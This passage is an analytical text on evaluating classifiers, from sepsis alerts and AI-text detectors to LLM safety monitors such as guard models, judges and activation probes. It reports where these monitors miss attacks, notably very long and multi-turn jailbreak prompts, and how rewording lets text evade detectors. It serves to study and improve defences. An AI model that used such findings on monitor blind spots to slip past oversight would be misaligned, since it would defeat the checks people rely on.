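The alerts may also have biased the results. Clinicians who saw them may have responded by ordering cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated accuracy, but sepsis was no more common than before the new model was in use, so the effect was probably small.

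Version 2 of Epic's model was better than the first version at every site, but comparing these results with the 0.63 from 2021 doesn't accurately measure the improvement. The first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same encounters as Version 2, and part of the difference between the two studies comes from their different patients and labels.

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. AUROC was 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the most common definition in research, and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. The model and encounters were the same each time, so the differences in AUROC come entirely from the definition.

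Their data also show how much the mix of patients affects the AUROC. Emergency patients who went home without being admitted made up 68% of encounters, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis, so they were mostly easy negatives. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The lower figure is more relevant to a doctor on a ward.

Dutta and colleagues write that performance did not degrade significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. But under the Sepsis-3 definition, there was a clear drop in AUROC, to 0.75, when they stopped counting at the first order for a lactic acid test. AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were in the comparison.

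### Counting patients or counting alerts

When a sepsis model issues a new score every 15 minutes, evaluators have to decide whether to count each patient or each prediction as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compares the two approaches on the same 31,951 hospitalizations, using version 2 of the model without local training.

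The usual method gives each hospitalization a single score. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 there were six false alerts for every true one.

They then evaluated the model hour by hour. At each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method had ignored false alarms that came long before a patient developed sepsis. It also made the model look better because most patients without sepsis had short stays, which gave the model little time to raise a false alarm.

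Wong and colleagues saw a smaller drop at their four sites, from an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 per encounter to one of 0.75 to 0.86 when they evaluated each score against the next four hours. Their sites had trained the model locally, and the two studies defined the hourly comparison differently, so the 0.62 may not be typical.

The right unit depends on how the hospital uses the alerts. A hospital that puts flagged patients on a watchlist once per stay can use the per-patient figures, but one where each alert interrupts a nurse needs the per-alert figures. This is another reason to write down, before testing, what will happen to a flagged case.

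### A 98% accurate detector of AI-written text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool meant to distinguish human writing from AI-generated text. The company advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) disputed both claims in its 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*.

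According to the complaint, two Norwegian students, not Workado, had built and trained the model for an undergraduate thesis and released it publicly. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text, on which the company had never tested the model. When the students tested it on non-academic text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-generated samples.

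In its April 2025 announcement, the FTC called the 53% an accuracy rate and compared the product to a coin toss. The complaint shows that the figure is recall, the share of AI-written texts that the detector flagged. A coin toss would also flag half of all human-written texts, and the detector probably flagged far fewer. If the 74.5% accuracy and the 53.2% recall come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human ones.

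The students, Sivesind and Winje, report in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models* that the detector had an accuracy of 98.2% and a recall of 99.7% on its original task, classifying abstracts, which implies a false positive rate of about 3%. On everyday text, the false positive rate barely increased, but recall fell by almost half. A change in prevalence alone can't cause that drop in recall. The detector had learned what ChatGPT's abstracts look like, and much other AI writing looks different.

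The FTC's evidence came from a second test, so it doesn't show how the tool performed on customers' text. The test was enough for the legal question of whether Workado had support for its claim. The FTC announced that the final order bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence.

### Essays by non-native English writers

For a student, the more serious error is a false accusation. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, tested seven detectors on essays written by people. The detectors were almost perfect on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. But they wrongly flagged an average of 61.22% of 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, as AI-generated (Liang, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and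 Information Ecosystems*, 2025). The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the 91.

This error comes from the mix of students. Suppose a fifth of a school's honest essays come from students who write like the TOEFL group, and the detectors make no mistakes on the rest. The detectors would wrongly flag about 12% of the school's honest essays, all of them by students in that group.

The writers of the two sets of essays probably also differed in age, and they had different assignments, but an experiment suggests that vocabulary was an important reason why the detectors flagged the two sets at different rates. When the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When the American essays were simplified, the detectors flagged more. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged also had lower perplexity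 than the rest, meaning that a language model could predict their wording more easily. The detectors therefore tended to treat plain, predictable wording as a sign of AI, so a student could reduce the risk of a false accusation by using AI to edit work they had written themselves.

Recall also fell when ChatGPT was given one further instruction, to use literary language. The best detection rate on its admission essays dropped from 100% to 13%. Any published recall for such a tool therefore depends on what writers do to avoid detection. These rates are for 2023 detectors, and current products may be much better or worse. A buyer would need new tests that report false positives separately for non-native writers and measure recall on text edited to escape detection.

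### Malware detectors tested on the past

Malware changes quickly because its developers are trying to evade detection, but published classifiers for Android malware had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue in *TESSERACT* that two errors commonly inflate such results: unrealistic class proportions and test sets that ignore the order in which apps appeared.

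Too much malware in the test set raises a detector's F1, just as too many harmful requests raised the filter's. A hypothetical detector catches 98% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. Its F1 is 0.98 if half the apps in the test set are malicious, but 0.49 if 1 in 100 is.

Errors in time order are harder to correct afterwards. If researchers collect apps over three years and split them at random into training and test sets, the classifier trains on some apps from the third year and is tested on some from the first. This would be impossible in practice, and it means the classifier has already seen later versions of malware that would have been new to it in use. In a realistic test, researchers train the classifier on all apps up to a certain date and test it on later ones, month by month. Harmless and malicious apps must also come from the same months, because otherwise the classifier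 can separate them by signs of their age.

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these requirements into an evaluation framework and applied it to three published classifiers, using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. Researchers can also use the framework to test remedies for declining performance, such as active learning, in which people label selected new apps for retraining. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

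This case combines an evaluation error with a real change. The month-to-month decline in the classifier's performance on a realistic test is real, and better evaluation can reveal it but not prevent it. The evaluator's error causes the gap between the scores from the random split and the realistic test, although the gap would be small if malware didn't change.

These problems extend well beyond Android. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers from leading security conferences over ten years and found widespread pitfalls in design, implementation and evaluation. Their survey covers how researchers tested their systems, so it doesn't show how many of those systems failed in use.

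### An eye-disease classifier that worked in use

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors screen for it with photographs of the eye. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked Google's algorithm after it had screened more than 600,000 patients. In a random sample of 4,537, it found 97.0% of cases of severe or worse disease, with a false positive rate of 3.6%. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, and the researchers considered none of these errors clinically important.

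*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports similar rates from a large test on images from Thailand's national screening program, though for moderate or worse disease. The classifier had a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 4%, compared with 74% and 2% for human graders.

Several of the Indian study's authors worked for Google, so independent confirmation would be valuable. But the study's sampling is a strength, because it drew patients at random during actual use instead of checking only those the classifier flagged. The task may also help, because a specialist can grade the same photograph that the algorithm analyzes, whereas the label for sepsis depends partly on what doctors decided to do. Even with these error rates, if 2% of patients had severe disease, only about 35% of those flagged for it would have it.

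Other retinopathy classifiers have done much worse in India. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports recall from 59.7% to 97.7% and false positive rates from 4% to 86% across several of them. Another algorithm, now a Zeiss product, was developed on photographs that experts took through dilated pupils with fixed cameras. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested it on photographs that field workers took house to house, using handheld cameras on undilated eyes. For disease serious enough to refer, recall was 62.7% and precision 29.6%. Because the photographs were taken so differently, the rates measured in the clinic were not a safe guide to how the algorithm would perform in the field.

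### What these cases can't establish

These cases don't show how often deployed classifiers fall short of their published scores, because researchers tend to investigate widely used products and regulators look for misleading claims. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally, so there is no evidence of whether many classifiers succeed or fail. Estimating the failure rate would require checking a random sample from a list of deployed classifiers.

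*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled validations of five Epic models, including those for sepsis, readmission and missed appointments. AUROC was lower and more variable in these outside studies than in Epic's own reports, so it seems less likely that the sepsis result was an isolated case. But all five models come from one company, and the review could only include hospitals that had studied them and published the results.

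Most cases also can't show how much of a gap comes from the evaluation method alone. Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different hospitals, years and patients, and used different labels. To isolate the effect of the label, someone would have to score the same hospitalizations under both definitions, as Dutta and colleagues did for version 2. Tuttle and colleagues did the equivalent for the unit of counting.

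Even with complete data, there may be no single way to divide a drop in precision among its causes. The detector that Workado used had a precision of 96.8% on a balanced set of abstracts. If it had the error rates inferred above for everyday text, and 1 in 10 texts was AI-generated, its precision would be about 58%. Changing the prevalence first lowers precision to 77%, so prevalence accounts for 20 of the 38 points lost. Changing the type of text first lowers precision only to 93%, so prevalence accounts for the other 34 points. Both calculations are correct, because each change increases the effect of the other.

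## Testing safety classifiers for language models

Companies that offer language models use classifiers to screen their traffic for dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a poisoning. They also screen for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. The filter in the running example is a simplified version of these classifiers. Researchers often test real classifiers on pooled public data sets in which about half the prompts are harmful.

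### Guard models, judges and probes

A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. A judge is a general-purpose language model given the text and written instructions for classifying it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking every request with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of the service.

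A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the internal numbers that the protected model computes anyway while it processes a prompt. The probes that these Google DeepMind researchers built cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a judge.

Guard models and probes usually produce a score, so developers can move the threshold. A judge often gives only a verdict, but rewording its instructions has an effect similar to moving a threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested one judge with four sets of instructions. One set caught 11% of prompt injections and flagged 1.4% of benign prompts, while another caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. Kramár and colleagues wrote eight alternatives to their own judge's instructions, and none lowered both error rates. Published error rates for a judge therefore apply only to the wording that was tested.

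### Holding out whole data sets

The usual benchmark pools several data sets of attacks with several data sets of benign prompts, splits the pool at random and reports accuracy, F1 or AUROC. Published classifiers have reached AUROCs above 0.99 this way. Fomin built a benchmark like this from 18 public data sets. It had 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A logistic regression probe that Fomin trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation.

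Fomin then left out one data set at a time, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the one left out. Fomin treated two very similar data sets as one, which left 17. The AUROC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. With three other language models, of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the drop was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.912 but low recall at a strict threshold. When Fomin set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.4% of benign prompts, it caught between 11.5% and 45.8% of attacks, depending on the type. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were malicious, at most about one flag in ten would be correct.

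Six of the data sets come with an official test set, so Fomin could compare the probe's accuracy on new prompts from a source used in training with its accuracy on prompts from a source left out of training.

| Data set | Contents | Familiar source | New source | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Half malicious | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | All malicious | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
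| Qualifire | 40% malicious | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | All benign emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% malicious | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| Safeguard | 30% malicious | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples, and the Deepset test has only 116 prompts, so the small gaps are uncertain. The Enron row is the most worrying for a classifier in everyday use. Every Enron email is benign, so all the errors are false alarms, and their rate rises from 0.8% to 17.4%.

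### How a classifier can learn the source

Eleven of the 17 data sets contain only one class, so anything that identifies one of these data sets also reveals the correct label. For example, every prompt in Mosscap is malicious and begins with the same instructions about guarding a password. A probe can score almost perfectly on new Mosscap prompts by recognising those instructions.

The Enron false alarms probably have a related cause. When Enron is left out of the training data, most of the remaining emails come from two collections of attacks placed in emails. A probe trained on this data may therefore learn to associate the email format with attacks.

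Fomin trained a second classifier on the activations that the probe used, and it named the data set a prompt came from 89% of the time. The probe could therefore have used the data set as a shortcut, but this does not prove that it did. Among the 50 most influential features of a related probe, Fomin identified 14 whose usefulness depended on particular data sets. Removing them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Part of the gap may arise simply because leaving out a data set can also remove the only examples of one type of attack.

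On five data sets that contain a real mixture of both classes, accuracy was on average 12.5 points lower when the data set was held out than in cross-validation, so single-class data sets don't explain the whole problem. The AUROC of 0.912 could exaggerate the loss because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. The accuracies also show a loss, and they avoid this problem because they are calculated separately for each data set.

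Easy benign sources make the loss look smaller than it is. Dolly and OpenOrca, two sets of ordinary instructions and questions, make up 19% of all prompts. Even when trained without the source being tested, the probe classified 99.6% of Dolly prompts and 98.0% of OpenOrca prompts correctly, so their gaps can't exceed 0.4 and 2.0 points. Including them lowers any average gap. It also raises the pooled AUROC, because they supply over a third of the benign prompts and almost any attack will score higher than they do.

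Balancing the classes within each data set changed held-out accuracy by 0.0 points, and balancing them globally changed it by −0.1. Fomin's probe already used class weights, which do very little when 47% of prompts are malicious. Neither kind of balancing could be expected to help much, because if all the training emails of some type are attacks, reweighting them doesn't add any harmless ones. Six other remedies changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the data sets, which suggests that those directions also carry information about harm.

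Testing on one held-out data set can overestimate a classifier's performance if a similar set stays in the training data. The benchmark has two sets of plainly harmful requests, and the probe caught 71.1% of them when each set was held out separately but 44.6% when both were held out together. The test can also underestimate performance, because a company can train on samples of its own traffic. It measures performance on an unfamiliar source, and the actual gap between benchmark and deployed performance depends on how unfamiliar the company's traffic is.

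Fomin published the paper at a conference workshop and works for Zenity, a security vendor that may benefit from showing that other detectors are unreliable. But the central result concerns Fomin's own probe, and others can check it because the data sets are public and the code is available.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their evaluation avoids some of these problems by reporting a separate false positive rate for each of four types of benign traffic and a separate miss rate (the share of attacks not flagged) for each of five types of attack. The table gives seven of these nine rates for three probes and a judge.

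| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False positives, very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False positives, short benign security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False positives, benign security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
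| Missed, short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, very long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed, attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The attention probe learns how much weight to give each part of a prompt. It missed a tenth of short attacks but seven eighths of very long ones, a gap that a test using only short prompts would not have shown. The researchers had trained it only on shorter prompts, while the long benign prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

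A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens had the opposite problem. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long benign prompts, compared with 1.9% of the short ones. A longer prompt is more likely to contain a token that misleads such a probe. The selected probe takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. An attention probe trained on long prompts also did well, but cost 22 times as much to train.

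The researchers set each probe's threshold on validation traffic whose benign prompts had nothing to do with coding, then tested the probes on traffic whose benign prompts were all about coding. The results therefore predict performance on new traffic better than they would if the thresholds had been tuned on the test distribution. The researchers also removed 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the underlying requests appeared in the training data.

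Some of the remaining samples were small. The false positive rates for benign security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so the selected probe's 11.5% is 7 out of 61, with a 95% interval of 6% to 22%. The long-attack rates are multiples of 1/231, and a sample of 231 is large enough to distinguish the attention probe from the selected probe, but not the selected probe from the judge.

To rank the classifiers, the researchers combined the nine rates into a weighted error. The weights are 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on security questions. The published totals come out right if the rates are first averaged within each of these groups:

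weighted error = (50 × ordinary false positives + 5 × misses + 2 × security false positives) / 57

Weights like these combine how common attacks are with how bad each kind of error is. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, counting the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate treats a missed attack as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

A classifier can have a good aggregate score and still fail badly on one type of input. The attention probe's 88% miss rate on long attacks adds only about 1.5 percentage points to its weighted error. It therefore ranks above a probe with a weighted error of 5.35%, which missed just 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long benign prompts. Under an earlier weighting, which gave misses a weight of 1, the attention probe ranked third even though it missed 92% of long attacks at the resulting threshold. Kramár and colleagues raised the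 weight to 5 because too many attacks were getting through, and they publish both rankings. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the weighted error from the separate rates.

On short prompts, the selected probe catches 91.4% of attacks and flags 0.7% of ordinary requests. If 1 request in 1,000 were an attack and the rest were ordinary, the probe's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be about 12%.

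### False alarms depend on who is asking

Using the same instructions throughout, the judge in the Google study flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts and 14.1% of benign security questions, almost 50 times the rate. The hypothetical filter had a similar problem with security professionals.

Fomin's probe shows the same dependence on source, with each benign data set held out in turn:

| Benign source | False positive rate |
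|---|---|
| Dolly, instructions | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca, instructions | 2.0% |
| SoftAge, prompts for language models | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts, varied requests | 7.6% |
| Enron, emails | 17.4% |

The overall rate of 6.8% depends on how many prompts Fomin took from each source. The rate could be closer to 17% for an assistant that mostly reads email, and closer to 1% for one that answers general questions. It varied even more for the judge that caught 93% of prompt injections, which flagged 40.6% of OpenOrca prompts and 91.1% of the harmless emails in a data set of prompt injections.

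Medicine is another difficult area, because doctors and students have good reasons to ask about overdoses and poisons. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four guard systems on 1,100 harmful medical requests and 1,000 benign clinical questions from a data set based on the US medical licensing exam. The last two columns of the table below compare F1 on this benchmark with what F1 would be if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful.

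| Guard system | Harmful requests blocked | Benign questions blocked | F1 on the benchmark | F1 at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 7.4% | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (3B) | 96.6% | 3.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 94.9% | 5.3% | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.63 | 0.27 |

The shares of harmful requests come from the paper's counts. The paper reports 97.5% for Granite Guardian and 98.5% for ShieldGemma, which don't match those counts.

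OpenAI's model has by far the lowest F1 of the four on the benchmark and by far the highest at the lower prevalence, so a buyer who ranked them by F1 would get opposite answers from the benchmark and from realistic traffic. At the lower prevalence, its precision would be about 19%, compared with 1.3% for Llama Guard. Its false positive rate is estimated from only two errors in 1,000 questions, but even at the upper end of the 95% interval (0.7%), its precision would be about 6%. The higher F1 doesn't make it the better choice for a hospital, because it misses more than half of the harmful requests.

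Exam questions may not represent what clinicians type into a chatbot, and real questions could be harder or easier to classify. The guard systems were not trained on this benchmark, so they can't have learned to tell its two sources apart. Li and colleagues report that Llama Guard wrongly blocked a benign question about which drugs relieve breathing distress in dying patients, which a palliative care team might well ask.

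### What a refusal rate measures

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest version has a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the version that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025.

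The 0.05% is the total share of traffic flagged in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, when the classifiers ran on real requests without blocking any. The description of this deployment omits the number of conversations and the confidence interval. Five flags in 10,000 conversations would be compatible with any rate from 0.02% to 0.12%, whereas a full month of traffic would make the sampling error negligible.

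The 0.38% is not directly comparable because Sharma and colleagues, in the abstract of their 2025 paper, call it an absolute increase in refusals, which would leave out flagged requests that the model would have refused anyway. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, and it flagged only 0.073% of production traffic. Measured against that figure, the reduction is about a third rather than seven eighths. Two intermediate designs flagged less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but took more compute to run.

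Their results also contain a small example of distribution shift. The researchers set the older design and one of the intermediate designs to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one flagged 0.073% and the other 0.038%. So two classifiers that flag equally often on public data can differ by about a factor of two in use, although these two may also have screened different traffic.

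Like any flag rate, a refusal rate mixes correct flags with false ones, so a rate of 0.05% is compatible with very different classifiers:

| Harmful share of traffic | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.04% | 19% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 95% | 0.003% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Harmful requests are rare enough that a refusal rate of 0.05% means the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, a stronger result than any of the public benchmarks here could provide. The refusal rate doesn't measure recall, because a classifier that flagged 0.05% of requests at random would have the same refusal rate and catch almost nothing.

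That ceiling applies to all traffic combined. If life scientists sent 0.1% of benign requests and the classifier flagged a fifth of them, they would add only 0.02 percentage points to the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than their other classifiers, but they don't give the rates.

The evidence about missed harm comes from testers paid to find weaknesses. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the older design, or 0.005 and 0.019 per thousand attempts. With only one weakness found, the 95% interval for the final system runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older design's rate. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the final system is more robust. It also doesn't estimate recall, because attempts by paid testers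 aren't a random sample of harmful requests.

### Does a benchmark's harmful share matter?

True and false positive rates don't depend on prevalence, which is one defence of benchmarks where half the examples are harmful. This justifies collecting extra attacks, but not reporting F1 or accuracy at 50% harmful. The defence also doesn't account for the mix of benign sources, which changed the false positive rate of Fomin's probe by a factor of more than 40.

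Choosing a threshold by F1 on such a benchmark makes the problem worse. Over all held-out prompts, Fomin's probe had its highest F1, 0.85, at a threshold of 0.01, compared with 0.79 at the default of 0.5. False alarms have little effect on F1 when almost half of all prompts are malicious. On traffic with 1 malicious prompt in 1,000, false alarms at so low a threshold would far outnumber real attacks.

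The rate of attacks varies. A new attack can spread within hours, and one person can send thousands of requests, so precision measured in a quiet week may not hold the next week. This is a good reason to report precision over a range of prevalences. But the number of false alarms per million benign requests stays the same if the benign traffic doesn't change, and it determines how many ordinary users a company turns away.

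A company may also care more about accounts than requests. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of benign ones, and that its errors are independent. It will almost certainly flag an account that sends ten harmful requests, but it will also flag about 10% of innocent accounts that send 100 requests each. In practice errors cluster, because the same user, such as a toxicologist, often asks many similar questions. As with the sepsis alerts, the evaluator has to count whatever unit the company acts on.

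### When a flag starts a second check

A flag need not lead to a refusal, which is the best answer to worries about low precision. In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute screens every request and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage. Suppose that 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and that the first stage passes on 99% of the harmful requests and 5% of the benign ones. The second stage then flags 96% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the benign ones.

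| | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed to the second stage | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by the second stage | 950 | 500 | 66% |

The cascade has the same 95% recall as the original filter, but 66% of its flags are correct instead of 4.5%. A flag from each stage multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by that stage's ratio of true to false positive rates, which is 19.8 for the first stage and 96 for the second. Neither stage alone would reach 10% precision.

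The calculation is correct only if the second stage's 96% and 1% were measured on requests that the first stage had passed on. If they were measured on all requests, the second stage may wrongly flag many of the same benign requests as the first. In the worst case, all 9,990 benign requests that make up its 1% are among the 49,950 passed on. The second stage then flags 20% of the benign requests it receives, and precision drops to about 9%, no better than the second stage alone. Recall depends much less on how the errors overlap. If the second stage catches 96% of all harmful requests, the cascade's recall is between 95% and 96%.

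In Anthropic's production system, a probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model, and the system finally flags 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage flags roughly 1 in 110 of the requests it receives. These figures come from real traffic, so they already include any overlap between the two stages' false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that a probe and a guard model agreed less in how they ranked attacks than two guard models did, which is a good reason to combine them. But they measured this on attempted attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the two stages wrongly flag the same benign requests, and precision depends mostly on that.

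Kramár and colleagues at Google found that passing about 8% of prompts from the selected probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either achieved alone, though the confidence intervals overlap. They ran both on the same test prompts, so their result accounts for prompts that both misclassify. But the test prompts are not a random sample of traffic, so the probe may pass on a different share in use.

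A cascade also reduces the labeling needed for testing. Estimating the example's overall false positive rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384 false alarms, and people would have to label about 770,000 random benign requests to find that many. Among benign requests that reach the second stage, 1 in 100 is a false alarm, so about 38,000 labels are enough. The share of requests that the first stage passes on can be calculated from the logs without any labeling.

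### Which pitfalls affect these classifiers

The best-supported pitfall is that a classifier's false positive rate varies with the kind of benign traffic. Fomin found this with a probe and a judge, and Google's researchers found it with several probes and judges on other data. A low average false positive rate on general prompts is not evidence that a classifier will rarely flag harmless prompts from doctors or security staff.

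Random splits of pooled data sets clearly overstate how well probes perform on new sources. The main evidence is one workshop paper, but it covers four language models. Google's probes failed on long prompts, which shows that probes can also fail when the form of the input changes. It is less certain that random splits overstate the performance of guard models, because Fomin did not retrain any with data sets held out.

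For any classifier with the error rates above, precision must fall sharply when few requests are harmful. None of these four papers gives the share of real requests that are harmful, so the size of the drop in production is unknown.

Ordinary leakage also occurs. Fomin found that 10.5% of the benchmark was exact copies shared between data sets, all of them benign. Holding out a whole data set still leaves copies of some of its prompts in the training data, although the paper suggests otherwise, so the probe's held-out results on benign prompts may be slightly too good. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers combined a probe with a guard model and used the same attacks to choose the weights and to test the combination. Equal weights did almost as well, so this can't have changed the result much. None of the four papers reports copying or synthesising prompts before splitting the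 data, the error that spoiled the preterm birth studies.

Distorted probabilities are very likely but may do little harm. Google's training set has 1,969 attacks and 1,206 ordinary prompts, so attacks make up 62% of it. If 1 real request in 1,000 is an attack and nothing else differs, a request that a probe trained on this set scores at 50% has about a 0.06% chance of being an attack. This would matter if someone read the score as the chance that a user is an attacker, but not while the researchers use it only with a threshold chosen on validation data. Fomin notes that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across data sets but reports no calibration curves.

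Poor recall in production is plausible but has not been shown. Google and Anthropic measured miss rates on attacks written by experts, generated by models or submitted by paid testers, and real users may send attacks that are easier or harder to catch. To measure recall in production, the companies would have to search the requests that their classifiers let through for missed attacks, and none of the four papers reports such a search.
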